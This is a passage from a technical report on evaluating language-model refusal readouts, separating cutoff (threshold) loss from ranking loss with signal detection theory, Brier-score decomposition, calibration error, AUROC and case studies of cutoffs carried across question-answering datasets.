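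So 0.26 of the original 0.36 balanced error came from the cutoff. The other 0.10 remained even though the AUROC within each scenario was 1.000. A probe can order the prompts perfectly within every scenario and still give one scenario higher scores than another, so no single cutoff works for all of them. Because the minimum loss is defined for a single cutoff, it includes these mistakes as ranking loss. A separate cutoff for each scenario would remove them, so a developer should check the AUROC over all questions pooled as well as within each group.

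### Precedents in psychology and speaker recognition

Psychologists met the same problem when they tested people's hearing. A listener hears a burst of noise and reports whether it contained a tone. One listener may report more tones than another because she hears better, or only because she is more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, separates sensitivity from the criterion for saying yes.

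In a refusal system, saying yes corresponds to answering. Let H be the share of known questions that the system answers and A the share of unknown questions that it answers. If the scores in both classes are normal with the same spread, then

sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(A),

criterion c = −½ · [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(A)].

With the old cutoff, the strong readout answers 84.1 percent of known questions and 15.9 percent of unknown ones, so d′ = 2 and c = 0. At its best cutoff, it answers 99.3 and 68.2 percent, so d′ = 2 and c = −1.47. The formulas recover the distance between the class means (d′) and the position of the cutoff (c) from the two percentages, without the individual scores. If the normal assumption is wrong, though, d′ can change when only the cutoff moves. The Refusal Index, a recent measure for language models that refuse with no visible cutoff, is also meant to separate ranking from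 the amount of refusal.

Speaker recognition came closer to today's refusal problem. A system scores whether two recordings come from the same person, and a cutoff turns the score into a decision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs evaluations that mainly measure detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates. The weights combine the cost assigned to each type of error with an assumed base rate. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) reports an actual cost, at the cutoff determined by those error costs and the base rate, and a minimum cost, at the cutoff that gives the lowest detection cost for the scores. When both are measured on the same trials, their difference is a threshold loss.

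The evaluation averaged its actual cost over two settings, which assumed that 1 and 5 percent of comparisons were genuine matches. With equal error costs, a system whose scores are true log-likelihood ratios (the logarithm of how much more likely the recordings are if they match than if they don't) should use cutoffs of log 99 = 4.60 and log 19 = 2.94. The offset for the product assistant is also 2.94 in size. Because the organisers set the cutoff from these figures, a participant whose scores were on the wrong scale lost points even if the scores ranked the comparisons very well.

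Some measures leave this loss out, such as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cutoff where both kinds of mistake occur at the same rate. NIST's account of the 2005 evaluation, *sre05 results*, notes that the equal error rate assumes the threshold is set optimally, while the detection cost depends on how well the system has set it.

Testing a single cutoff covers only one combination of error weights and base rate. Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, proposed a measure that covers a range of these combinations and splits into a discrimination part and a calibration part. *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) shows the same comparison in a graph of the actual and minimum error rates at every operating point. The cutoff is right where the curves touch, and the gap between them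 elsewhere is the threshold loss.

The need for a wider range became clear in 2010, when NIST changed its cost criterion by two orders of magnitude. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011) reports that participants at first did not know how to calibrate their systems for the new criterion, and that the organisers underestimated how many test trials it required. Estimating an error rate for rare cases takes a lot of data. The 2014 comparison of calibrations used about 9 million test trials, of which 0.1 percent were genuine matches. Refusal test sets are far smaller, so they give much less certain estimates of the best cutoff at a low base rate.

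### Splitting the Brier score

Some readouts produce probabilities, and researchers often judge these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a known question, 0 for an unknown one). Lower is better. In 1973 Murphy split this score into three terms, which meteorologists call reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, use the form

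Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the Brier score from predicting the overall share of known questions for every question, and it equals π(1 − π). Discrimination is how much the readout could improve on that score if someone corrected its probabilities without changing their order. Miscalibration is the loss from leaving them uncorrected.

The corrected probabilities are hard to find. Researchers traditionally sorted forecasts into bins and counted the outcomes in each. When Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, the three calibration plots looked drastically different. Murphy's split also stops being exact when forecasts take continuous values. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the score rises.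 The standard algorithm puts the outcomes in order of score and merges neighbours wherever the sequence falls.

For the ten questions worked by hand earlier, the outcomes from lowest score to highest are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The sequence falls twice, from the fourth to the fifth and from the sixth to the seventh. Replacing both outcomes in each pair with their average gives the corrected probabilities 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, ½, ½, 1, 1, 1. Treated as probabilities, the original scores have a Brier score of 0.1405. The corrected probabilities score 0.10, and a constant ½ scores 0.25. Miscalibration is the difference between the first two Brier scores, 0.0405. Discrimination is the difference between the last two, 0.15, and uncertainty is the constant's score, 0.25. Squaring the ten original scores raises their Brier score to 0.158, and the whole increase is miscalibration because the order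 stays the same.

The four questions at ½ are also why cutoffs of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.75 all lead to two mistakes on this set. When both kinds of mistake count equally, it makes no difference whether the system answers all four, refuses all four, or answers only the top two.

*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) states that the isotonic terms equal Murphy's when Murphy's method uses each distinct forecast value as a bin and the observed frequencies do not fall from one bin to the next.

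Threshold loss is a special case of the miscalibration term. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the same split works for any proper scoring rule, meaning one for which stating the true probability gives the best expected result. The error rate at a probability cutoff of ½ is such a rule, although a weak one, since only the side of the cutoff matters. With the error rate in place of the Brier score, the strong readout's old probabilities at π = 5 percent give

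0.1587 = 0.1182 − 0.0095 + 0.0500.

The first term on the right is the threshold loss. The second is the gain over always answering that comes from the score's ranking, about one percentage point.

The Brier score depends on the value of each probability, not only on which side of a cutoff it falls. In the normal-score example, the readout's probabilities are perfectly calibrated on the balanced test set. The next table shows the results at π = 5 percent when the developers keep those probabilities and when they apply the label-shift correction.

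| | π = 50% | π = 5%, old probabilities | π = 5%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.138 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Brier score | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.032 |

The first two columns happen to have the same total because of symmetry, just as accuracy happened to be the same at cutoff 0. A developer who monitored only the Brier score would see no change, even though the probabilities are badly wrong for the new mix.

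The first and third columns show why Brier scores from different base rates aren't comparable. The readout ranks equally well and is perfectly calibrated in both, yet its Brier score falls from 0.112 to 0.032, mostly because questions are easier to guess when 95 percent of them are known. A system that always predicted the base rate would score 0.048 at π = 5 percent, less than half the strong readout's score on the balanced set.

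Zhang and colleagues' probes show the same effect on real questions. Their labels record whether a passage contains the answer. Half of their test questions from SQuAD 2.0 were unanswerable, compared with 260 of 1,280 (about 20%) from RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents.

| Qwen2.5-7B probe | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.088 | 0.028 |
| Miscalibration | 0.006 | 0.013 |
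| Discrimination | 0.167 | 0.147 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.162 |
| AUROC | 0.947 | 0.996 |

The Brier score on RepLiQA is about a third of the one on SQuAD 2.0. Dividing each score by its uncertainty term, as Ferrer and Ramos suggest, gives 0.17 for RepLiQA and 0.35 for SQuAD 2.0, a ratio of about half. Normalising doesn't make the figures fully comparable, though. In the normal-score example, the calibrated readout's normalised score rises from 0.45 at π = 50 percent to 0.67 at π = 5 percent, which suggests it is worse at the lower base rate, while its raw Brier score suggests it is better.

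Which of two readouts scores better can depend on the base rate. On RepLiQA, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier that used only the number of words in the question and the passage. Its Brier score was 0.041, worse than the Qwen probe's 0.028. On the unanswerable questions alone, the classifier scored 0.050 and the probe 0.098, and the classifier also did better when the researchers weighted the two classes equally. Answerable questions outnumber unanswerable ones by about four to one in that set, so the overall score mostly reflects the answerable questions, on which the probe does better.

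The uncertainty term is the same for every readout on a given set of questions, so the split is useful for comparing readouts. Zhang and colleagues compared probes whose training data included the passages for unanswerable questions with probes whose training data left those passages out. For Qwen on SQuAD 2.0, the Brier scores were 0.088 and 0.106, respectively. The discrimination terms differed by 0.015 and the miscalibration terms by only 0.002. Most of the gap was therefore a difference in ranking, which no new cutoff could have closed.

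### Calibration error measures something else

Papers on language models more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated probability, find the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. ECE and threshold loss are easy to confuse because both depend on the numerical values of the scores.

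Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. If half of its answers are wrong, its ECE is 0.45, which is very poor. A cutoff of 0.85 makes no mistakes, so its threshold loss is zero. A cutoff of 0.5 accepts every wrong answer, so its threshold loss is 0.5 when both kinds of error are weighted equally. ECE is 0.45 in both cases because it does not depend on the cutoff.

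At the opposite extreme, Ferrer and Ramos describe a classifier that outputs the overall class frequencies for every input. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its output carries no information about any individual question. With a cutoff derived from the costs, it has no threshold loss, so all of its loss is ranking loss.

At π = 5 percent, the strong readout's old probabilities have an ECE of 0.20 at every penalty λ, even though the old cutoff is badly misplaced at λ = 1 and ideal at λ = 19.

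Calibration error sets an upper limit on threshold loss. Suppose a correct answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a refusal scores zero. The system answers when its stated probability q is above ½. If answers with that q are correct with frequency p, a wrong decision to answer or refuse loses |2p − 1| points on average, which is twice the distance from p to ½. The decision is wrong only when p and q are on opposite sides of ½, so p is at least as far from q as from ½. Averaged over all questions, the threshold loss is therefore at most twice the calibration error, if that error is measured exactly, without bins. A small calibration error guarantees a small threshold loss at that cutoff, but a large one may do no harm, because most of the error may fall on questions far from the cutoff.

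In experiments, calibration error (ECE) and ranking quality (AUROC) often vary separately. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, scoring each answer by the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83), which ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.21, which could easily be chance. The newest of these models date from 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

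In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) scored answers from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by the average probability of the generated tokens. They found both poor calibration (ECE of 0.48 to 0.72) and poor ranking (AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81). They point out that rescaling the score can remove its overall offset but cannot change any result that depends only on rank, such as AUROC. A developer could therefore remove most of the calibration error and still have a score that is mediocre at ranking answers.

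Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration metrics should play no part in judging how good a system is. If one system has the lower calibration error and another the lower error rate, developers can't tell from those two figures which to deploy, but they can from the expected cost. Ferrer and Ramos keep calibration metrics for diagnosis during development, where they prefer calibration loss to ECE. Calibration loss is the expected cost before recalibration minus the expected cost after it. Threshold loss is calibration loss for one choice of costs, and developers can likewise use it to see what they can repair without a new score.

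### Which metrics move with the base rate

The next table gives seven common metrics for the strong readout under label shift. It uses a cutoff of 0.5, which is slightly too high even for the balanced set, because at a cutoff of 0 accuracy would happen to stay constant as the share of unknown questions changes. F1 and the precision-recall area treat refusals as detections of unknown questions. The precision-recall area averages precision over all correct refusal rates. The risk-coverage area averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better. The Brier score assumes that probabilities are calibrated at each base rate.

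| Metric | Depends on the cutoff | Depends on the base rate | π = 50% | π = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | yes | 81.2% | 70.4% |
| F1 | yes | yes | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Balanced accuracy | yes | no | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Precision-recall area | no | yes | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Risk-coverage area | no | yes | 0.197 | 0.006 |
| Brier score | no | yes | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| AUROC | no | no | 0.92 | 0.92 |

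The scores within each class are the same in both sets, yet the readout looks much worse in the second set by F1 or precision-recall area and much better by risk-coverage area or Brier score. A common adjustment to the risk-coverage area subtracts the area of an ideal system that refuses every wrong answer before any correct one. The difference still depends on the share of unknown questions, falling from about 0.04 to 0.005.

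Balanced accuracy can't reveal that a change in base rate has misplaced the cutoff. It gives the two classes equal weight whatever their frequency, so it is always highest at the cutoff that suits a balanced set. At π = 5 percent, the strong readout's balanced accuracy is 84.1 percent at the old cutoff of 0, but 65.6 percent at the cutoff that gives the fewest mistakes.

The "no" entries for base rate hold only under label shift. A change in the mix of topics, as in the earlier two-topic example, can lower the AUROC even when nothing is wrong with the readout.

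### The dispute over AUROC

AUROC is the natural measure of ranking because it is the only metric in the table that depends on neither the cutoff nor the base rate. Critics object that it averages over all cutoffs, which no deployed system does. For example, a medical assistant may need an error rate below 5 percent among its answers, but AUROC gives cutoffs that let through most of the unknown questions as much weight as those strict enough to meet that limit.

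Two scores with the same AUROC can perform very differently on the questions the system answers. Suppose there are 500 known and 500 unknown questions. Score A ranks 50 of the unknown questions above every known one and the other 450 below. Score B ranks 50 of the known questions below every unknown one and the other 450 above. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, because a random known question scores higher than a random unknown one 90 percent of the time. With score B, the system can answer 450 questions without a mistake. With score A, the first 50 answers are all wrong and selective risk never falls below 50 in 550, or about 9 percent, so no cutoff can achieve a 5 percent error rate unless the system refuses everything.

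Real readouts can behave like score A. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) examines semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For Qwen3 4B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.844, but many right and wrong answers had zero entropy because all the samples agreed, so no entropy cutoff could separate them. On biomedical questions with Ministral 8B, the entropy methods could not bring the error rate below 15 percent except at trivial coverage. Even with the cutoff tuned for a strict target, the error rate on the test set stayed well above that target. Adding a probe trained to predict correctness lowered the minimum achievable error rate.

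The other objection is that a high AUROC can go with a small practical benefit when unknown questions are rare. In the balanced set, the strong readout at its best cutoff avoids 68 percent of the loss of a system that ignores the score. At π = 5 percent and λ = 1, it avoids only 19 percent, although its AUROC is 0.92 in both cases.

These are good reasons not to choose a system by AUROC alone, but the alternatives critics propose can't replace it for every purpose. Phillips and colleagues recommend using the risk-coverage area and a measure of how closely the error rate matches its target alongside global metrics such as AUROC. The first depends on the base rate, as the table shows. The second depends on both the cutoff and the ranking, so a developer can't tell from a bad value alone which of the two to fix.

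The usual reply to both objections is to report the full ROC curve with the cutoff in use marked on it. The curve would show that score A, unlike score B, starts with wrong answers. It also gives both refusal rates at every cutoff. If the change in traffic is a label shift, anyone who knows the base rate and the penalty can therefore calculate the loss at the marked cutoff and the lowest loss on the curve. For the product assistant, a loss of 0.159 at the old cutoff and 0.041 at the best one could have been predicted from the balanced test set's curve before any customer used it.

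## What happened when cutoffs were carried to new question sets

In the examples so far, the change in the questions was known exactly. Researchers who carry a cutoff from one dataset to another usually change both the base rate and the kind of question, so they have to work out afterwards which change made the results worse. They can narrow this down by holding the base rate fixed or by using a metric that does not depend on it, such as balanced accuracy.

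### Where the base rate changed

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six methods for detecting hallucinated answers on four small open-weight models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, for a total of 200 answers per dataset. The models hallucinated in 93 percent of answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, 74 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and 2.5 percent on ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice school science questions. If an unknown question is one that the model answers wrongly, these percentages are the base rates of unknown questions.

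For each method, Cherif chose the cutoff with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to all three. Flagging an answer corresponds to refusing. The table gives the average F1 over the six methods, and its last row gives the F1 of flagging every answer, which equals 2π/(1 + π).

| Cutoff chosen on | Tested on ARC-Challenge (π = 2.5%) | Tested on Natural Questions (π = 74%) | Tested on TruthfulQA (π = 93%) |
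|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag everything) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A cutoff chosen on TruthfulQA gets an F1 of 0.85 there and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Most of that gap arises because F1 depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong. When that share is 2.5 percent, even a good detector flags more correct answers than wrong ones. The strong readout from the earlier examples, with an AUROC of 0.92, could reach an F1 of only about 0.43 at this base rate with the best possible cutoff. At a base rate of 93 percent, a system that flags every answer, without using a score, gets 0.96.

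Comparing scores within one column is fairer because the base rate is the same. On ARC-Challenge, replacing the imported cutoff with a local one raises F1 from 0.06 to 0.19, so the imported cutoff lowered F1 by 0.13. Even this figure is unreliable, because it depends on only five wrong answers. A detector that flags six answers and catches one of the five gets an F1 of 0.18, and catching a second by chance would double that.

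The cutoff matters more in the other direction, from ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA. F1 on TruthfulQA falls from 0.85 with a local cutoff to 0.39 with the ARC-Challenge cutoff. If about 93 percent of the flagged answers were wrong, an F1 of 0.39 means that the detectors caught only a quarter of the wrong answers. As the label-shift formula predicts, a cutoff chosen where mistakes are rare flags too few answers where mistakes are common. The odds of a wrong answer are 518 times as high on TruthfulQA as on ARC-Challenge. For the strong readout, that change would move the best cutoff by 3.1 standard deviations, which is more than the distance between the two class means.

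But the change wasn't a pure label shift, because the AUROC also changed. For agreement between samples, it was 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.93 on ARC-Challenge. The second figure is imprecise because ARC-Challenge had only five wrong answers, but its 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.88 to 0.98, is well above the first. The score distributions within the classes therefore changed along with the base rate, which is unsurprising because TruthfulQA answers were free text and ARC-Challenge answers were multiple choice. We can't tell from F1 how much of the loss came from each change.

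Cherif concludes that developers need a separate cutoff for each domain. That is probably right, but the F1 figures also show that some detectors were of little use even with a local cutoff. On both datasets with many hallucinations, the local cutoff did worse than flagging every answer. The best of the six methods had an AUROC of only 0.69 over all 600 answers.

### When unknown questions become more common and harder

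An increase in the base rate often comes from a new kind of unknown question. For example, if someone asks a system that answers questions about live video what a person is about to pick up, the system should wait until the video has shown it. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of video-language models to detect whether the evidence had arrived. Their labels came from timestamps in the datasets, not from the models' answers. In their main setup, they used 16-second windows of video as inputs and labeled a window ready if it covered all of the evidence for the question and not ready if it covered none. Across seven models, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.905.

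Many windows cover only part of the evidence. Ben-Ami and colleagues left these out when they fitted and scored the probes, but counted them as not ready when they tested a policy that decides when to answer, because a real system has to handle them. The policy therefore has to deal with a higher share of what this report calls unknown cases than the probe was fitted on, and the added cases are harder to recognise.

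In the normal-score example, ready windows have a mean score of +1 and windows without evidence have a mean of −1. The two groups are equally common, so the best cutoff is 0. Adding a third group of the same size, made up of partly covered windows with a mean score of 0, raises the base rate of windows that aren't ready from one half to two thirds. The label-shift formula moves the cutoff to 0.35, but the best cutoff is now 0.75.

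| Cutoff | Ready: answered | No evidence: refused | Partial evidence: refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| 0.35 (corrected for the base rate) | 74.3% | 91.1% | 63.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.75 (best) | 59.8% | 96.0% | 77.4% | 77.7% |

The formula moves the cutoff in the right direction but not far enough, because it assumes the new unknown questions resemble the old ones. The AUROC also falls from 0.92 to 0.84, so even the best cutoff cannot restore the original accuracy of 84.1 percent.

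The choice of unknown cases can matter even more. As a baseline, Ben-Ami and colleagues tested a score that used only the time in the video. When the not-ready windows all came from before the evidence, its AUROC was 0.950, because later windows were nearly always ready ones. When they also took not-ready windows from after the evidence, the AUROC fell to 0.527, close to chance. The score would have looked excellent if tested only on the first set of windows, but no new cutoff would have made it work on the second.

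### Failures with half the questions unanswerable

If the base rate is one half in both the old and the new question sets, a change in base rate cannot have misplaced the cutoff. If the two refusal rates still change at a fixed cutoff, there must have been a score shift, meaning that questions of the same class are receiving different scores, because each rate depends only on those scores and the cutoff.

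*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* provides the clearest test. The researchers took 4,000 questions with passages from each of four datasets, half of them unanswerable from the passage. For each dataset, they found a direction in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT that separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and chose a cutoff on 800 validation questions. They then tested every direction, unchanged, on 2,000 questions from each dataset, first with its original cutoff and then with one chosen on the new dataset's validation questions.

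The four datasets make a question unanswerable in different ways. For SQuAD 2.0, people wrote plausible questions about a passage that the passage does not answer. MuSiQue's questions require several paragraphs to answer, and its unanswerable versions replace one or more of those paragraphs with similar ones. The next table shows the results of transfer between these two datasets. For comparison, the last column gives the accuracy of a direction found on the test dataset itself.

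| Model, direction from → tested on | Correct refusal rate, old cutoff | False refusal rate, old cutoff | Accuracy, old cutoff | Accuracy, new cutoff | Accuracy, local direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SQuAD → MuSiQue | 97.9% | 83.6% | 57.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| Llama, MuSiQue → SQuAD | 18.5% | 0.4% | 59.1% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Gemma, SQuAD → MuSiQue | 96.5% | 77.0% | 59.8% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
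| Gemma, MuSiQue → SQuAD | 42.1% | 2.7% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 84.2% |

With the SQuAD cutoff, Llama's readout would refuse nearly every MuSiQue question, including five in six of the answerable ones. With the MuSiQue cutoff, it would answer nearly every SQuAD question. One would expect both results if answerable and unanswerable questions each score lower in MuSiQue than in SQuAD. Perhaps the model represents a passage assembled from several paragraphs as less complete, but the researchers did not test for a cause.

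The new cutoff brings Llama's accuracy to within 0.2 points of the local direction's in both cases, so nearly all of the loss came from the misplaced cutoff. A developer who looked only at the 57.2 percent figure would have discarded a readout that ranks MuSiQue questions as well as one built for them.

By contrast, a new cutoff raises accuracy by only 3 points in Gemma's transfer from MuSiQue to SQuAD, leaving it 11.5 points below the local direction's. The transferred direction ranks the SQuAD questions worse than the local direction does. Accuracy with the old cutoff was the highest of the four transfers in the table, so you could not tell from it that this was the one a new cutoff would not fix.

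Over all 24 transfers (twelve for each model), local directions had an average accuracy of 83.1 percent. Imported directions averaged 73.1 percent with their old cutoffs and 79.8 percent with new ones, so new cutoffs recovered about two thirds of the average loss. The loss varied widely between transfers. For example, on RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents, Llama's SQuAD direction had an accuracy of 91.7 percent with its old cutoff, and a new cutoff made almost no difference.

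The result for Llama's direction from Natural Questions, tested on MuSiQue, is hard to explain. The new cutoff lowered the false refusal rate only from 71.8 to 70.7 percent. The researchers choose the cutoff whose refusal rates have the smallest straight-line distance from the ideal, which is refusing 100 percent of unknown questions and 0 percent of known ones. On the test questions, the new cutoff's distance is 0.708, while refusing half of each class at random would give 0.707. A direction that ranks questions very poorly could produce this result, but the researchers describe this one as separating the classes clearly on every dataset. On the two other datasets, their new cutoffs for this direction also barely differ from the old one. An error in choosing the cutoffs for this direction seems more likely, though the paper does not discuss it.

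For Llama's SQuAD direction on MuSiQue, moving only the cutoff changed the signal detection measure d′ from 1.06 to 1.47, so the scores evidently don't follow two normal curves of equal width. Someone who compared the two values would wrongly conclude that the ranking had improved.

The study also compares its directions with a logistic regression classifier trained on hidden states. On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 30.2 points for the classifier and 7.4 for the directions. This share is only the correct refusal rate, which a system can raise by refusing more questions of every kind, as the 97.9 percent in the first row of the table shows. With the old cutoffs, the directions were significantly more accurate than the classifier in 7 of 12 transfers for each model. When the researchers gave the directions new cutoffs, they were better in 11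 of 12 for Llama and 10 of 12 for Gemma. But the classifier kept its old cutoff and might have gained as much from a new one, so the larger advantage isn't evidence that the directions rank questions better.

Some of the loss that remains after a new cutoff comes from wrong labels and unclear questions or passages rather than from the readout. The researchers examined 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions by hand and judged that 26 had the wrong label. They attributed 53 to a failure of the direction and most of the rest to unclear passages or questions. Loss caused by wrong labels looks like ranking loss because no cutoff can remove it.

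### New scenarios and a cutoff with no margin

Zhang and colleagues' constructed task, used earlier to show how a new cutoff can repair most of a probe's errors, also helps show where such a shift comes from. In one scenario, an interviewer talks to a teenager and a middle-aged man about technology, and the question is which of them found it too exhausting to keep up. The evidence prompt adds a sentence saying it was the man. The irrelevant prompt adds a sentence of matching length saying that each carried a small notebook. The background prompt adds nothing.

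The researchers used two kinds of probe, a logistic regression and the difference between class means, on two models. The probes learned to tell evidence prompts from irrelevant ones on seven scenarios at a time, with 84 prompts of each kind. The test on 24 new scenarios used 288 evidence prompts and 576 irrelevant ones, so the share of irrelevant prompts rose from one half to two thirds. Balanced accuracy removes the effect of that change.

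| Model and probe | AUROC within each scenario | Balanced accuracy, old cutoff | Balanced accuracy, new cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, logistic | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mean difference | 0.986 | 0.819 | 0.873 |
| Gemma-2-9B, logistic | 1.000 | 0.589 | 0.920 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mean difference | 0.970 | 0.570 | 0.810 |

For Gemma's logistic probe, the new cutoff removes 0.33 of the 0.41 balanced error. For Qwen, which probe is better depends on the cutoffs. The mean-difference probe is far better with the old cutoffs and slightly worse with the new ones.

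One possible reason the scores moved relative to the cutoff is that the unknown prompts were of a new kind. In training, only the evidence prompts contained an extra sentence, so a probe could have partly relied on its presence, in which case an irrelevant sentence would also raise the score. This can't be the whole explanation, because probes that had seen irrelevant sentences in training also did poorly with their old cutoffs, at 0.766 for Qwen and 0.682 for Gemma in one version. Another possible reason is that the scenarios were new, and each may raise or lower the scores of all its prompts.

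The third is the rule for choosing the old cutoff, which picked the one with the highest balanced accuracy on the training prompts. A logistic probe with several thousand dimensions can usually separate 168 prompts completely, leaving a gap between the highest-scoring background prompt and the lowest-scoring evidence prompt. The rule considered only the prompts' own scores as cutoffs, and it counted a prompt as answerable only if it scored above the cutoff. If the separation was complete, the only cutoff that classified every training prompt correctly was therefore the score of the highest background prompt, at the bottom of the gap. A new unsupported prompt that scored even slightly higher would receive an answer. A cutoff in the middle of the gap would have fitted the training prompts equally well and left some room for error.

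The task is artificial, and its high scores don't show that the probes used the meaning of the passages, because classifiers that used only the words in the context reached a balanced accuracy above 0.989 with a new cutoff.

### How much of the loss was ranking

Misplaced cutoffs explain most of the loss in these two studies, but balanced accuracy can also be low after a transfer because the score was mediocre to begin with. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) carried cutoffs between datasets on a larger scale in *Lowest Span Confidence*. Their score averages the token probabilities within each word of the model's answer, then averages each pair of neighbouring words, and takes the lowest result. An answer with one doubtful phrase therefore gets a low score even if the model was sure of the rest.

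The researchers used four question-answering datasets and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A question counted as known if the model's answer was close enough to a reference answer, measured either by shared wording or by similar meaning. They chose a cutoff on each dataset and applied it to the other three. Four source datasets, three targets for each, four models and two measures of closeness gave 96 transfers.

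Their cutoff maximised Youden's J, which is the correct refusal rate minus the false refusal rate. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so the same cutoff maximises both, and a pure label shift would not move it.

The average balanced accuracy after transfer was 69.3 percent, and the averages for different pairs of source and target datasets ranged from 62.4 to 75.1 percent. Carrying the cutoff to new questions does not explain all of the roughly 30-point shortfall from perfect accuracy, because the readout's average AUROC on these datasets was 0.793, and a score of that quality makes many mistakes at any cutoff. If the scores in both classes were normal with equal spread, the best possible balanced accuracy would be Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2), or 71.8 percent. The next table gives the same estimate for four of the scores the researchers compared.

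| Score | Average AUROC | Estimated balanced accuracy at the best cutoff | Balanced accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest pair of words | 0.793 | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Lowest single word | 0.797 | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| Lowest pair of tokens | 0.773 | 70.2% | 65.7% |
| Lowest single token | 0.750 | 68.3% | 64.3% |

By this estimate, the cutoff accounted for only 2 or 3 points of the shortfall for the word-based scores and 4 or 5 points for the token-based ones. The rest was ranking loss. Real scores are not normally distributed, so differences of a point or two between the scores may mean nothing. The broad division between cutoff and ranking loss is more reliable, because a score with an AUROC near 0.8 usually cannot reach a balanced accuracy much above 75 percent with any single cutoff.

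Better cutoffs would therefore have improved these readouts little on average, whereas Llama's SQuAD direction gained 20 points on MuSiQue. Qiao and colleagues present the 69.3 percent as evidence that their cutoff carries over well, and the estimate supports that claim. It also suggests that much of their readout's 5-point lead over the lowest single token comes from better ranking.

How well some scores ranked right answers above wrong ones depended on the dataset. The average log-probability of an answer's tokens, a common measure of confidence, had an AUROC of 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA but 0.39 on SQuAD, with answers labelled by meaning. Wrong answers on SQuAD tended to receive higher confidence than right ones, so changing the cutoff can't correct the problem.

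The directions from *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* had a milder form of the same problem outside reading comprehension. On SelfAware, which includes questions that are subjective or have no agreed answer, new cutoffs raised F1 from 46–57 percent to 71–79 percent. On CREPE, a set of questions that may contain a false assumption, they raised F1 from 36–46 percent to only 59–62 percent. The directions still separated answerable from unanswerable questions to some extent on both sets, but much less well on CREPE.

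### Reading the cause from the refusal rates

Each cause produces a different pattern in the two refusal rates, the AUROC and the best cutoff, which is the one that gives the fewest mistakes. The first five rows of the table start from the strong readout with its cutoff at 0 and half of the questions unknown. At that starting point, the correct refusal rate is 84.1 percent, the false refusal rate is 15.9 percent and the AUROC is 0.92. The last row repeats the earlier two-topic example, whose readout gives accurate probabilities.

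| What changed | Correct refusal rate | False refusal rate | AUROC | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate, from 50% to 5% | same | same | same | falls to −1.47 |
| All scores drop by 1 | rises to 97.7% | rises to 50.0% | same | falls to −1 |
| Both of these | rises to 97.7% | rises to 50.0% | same | falls to −2.47 |
| Unknown questions score 1 higher | falls to 50.0% | same | falls to 0.76 | rises to 0.5 |
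| The class means move together, to −0.5 and +0.5 | falls to 69.1% | rises to 30.9% | falls to 0.76 | same |
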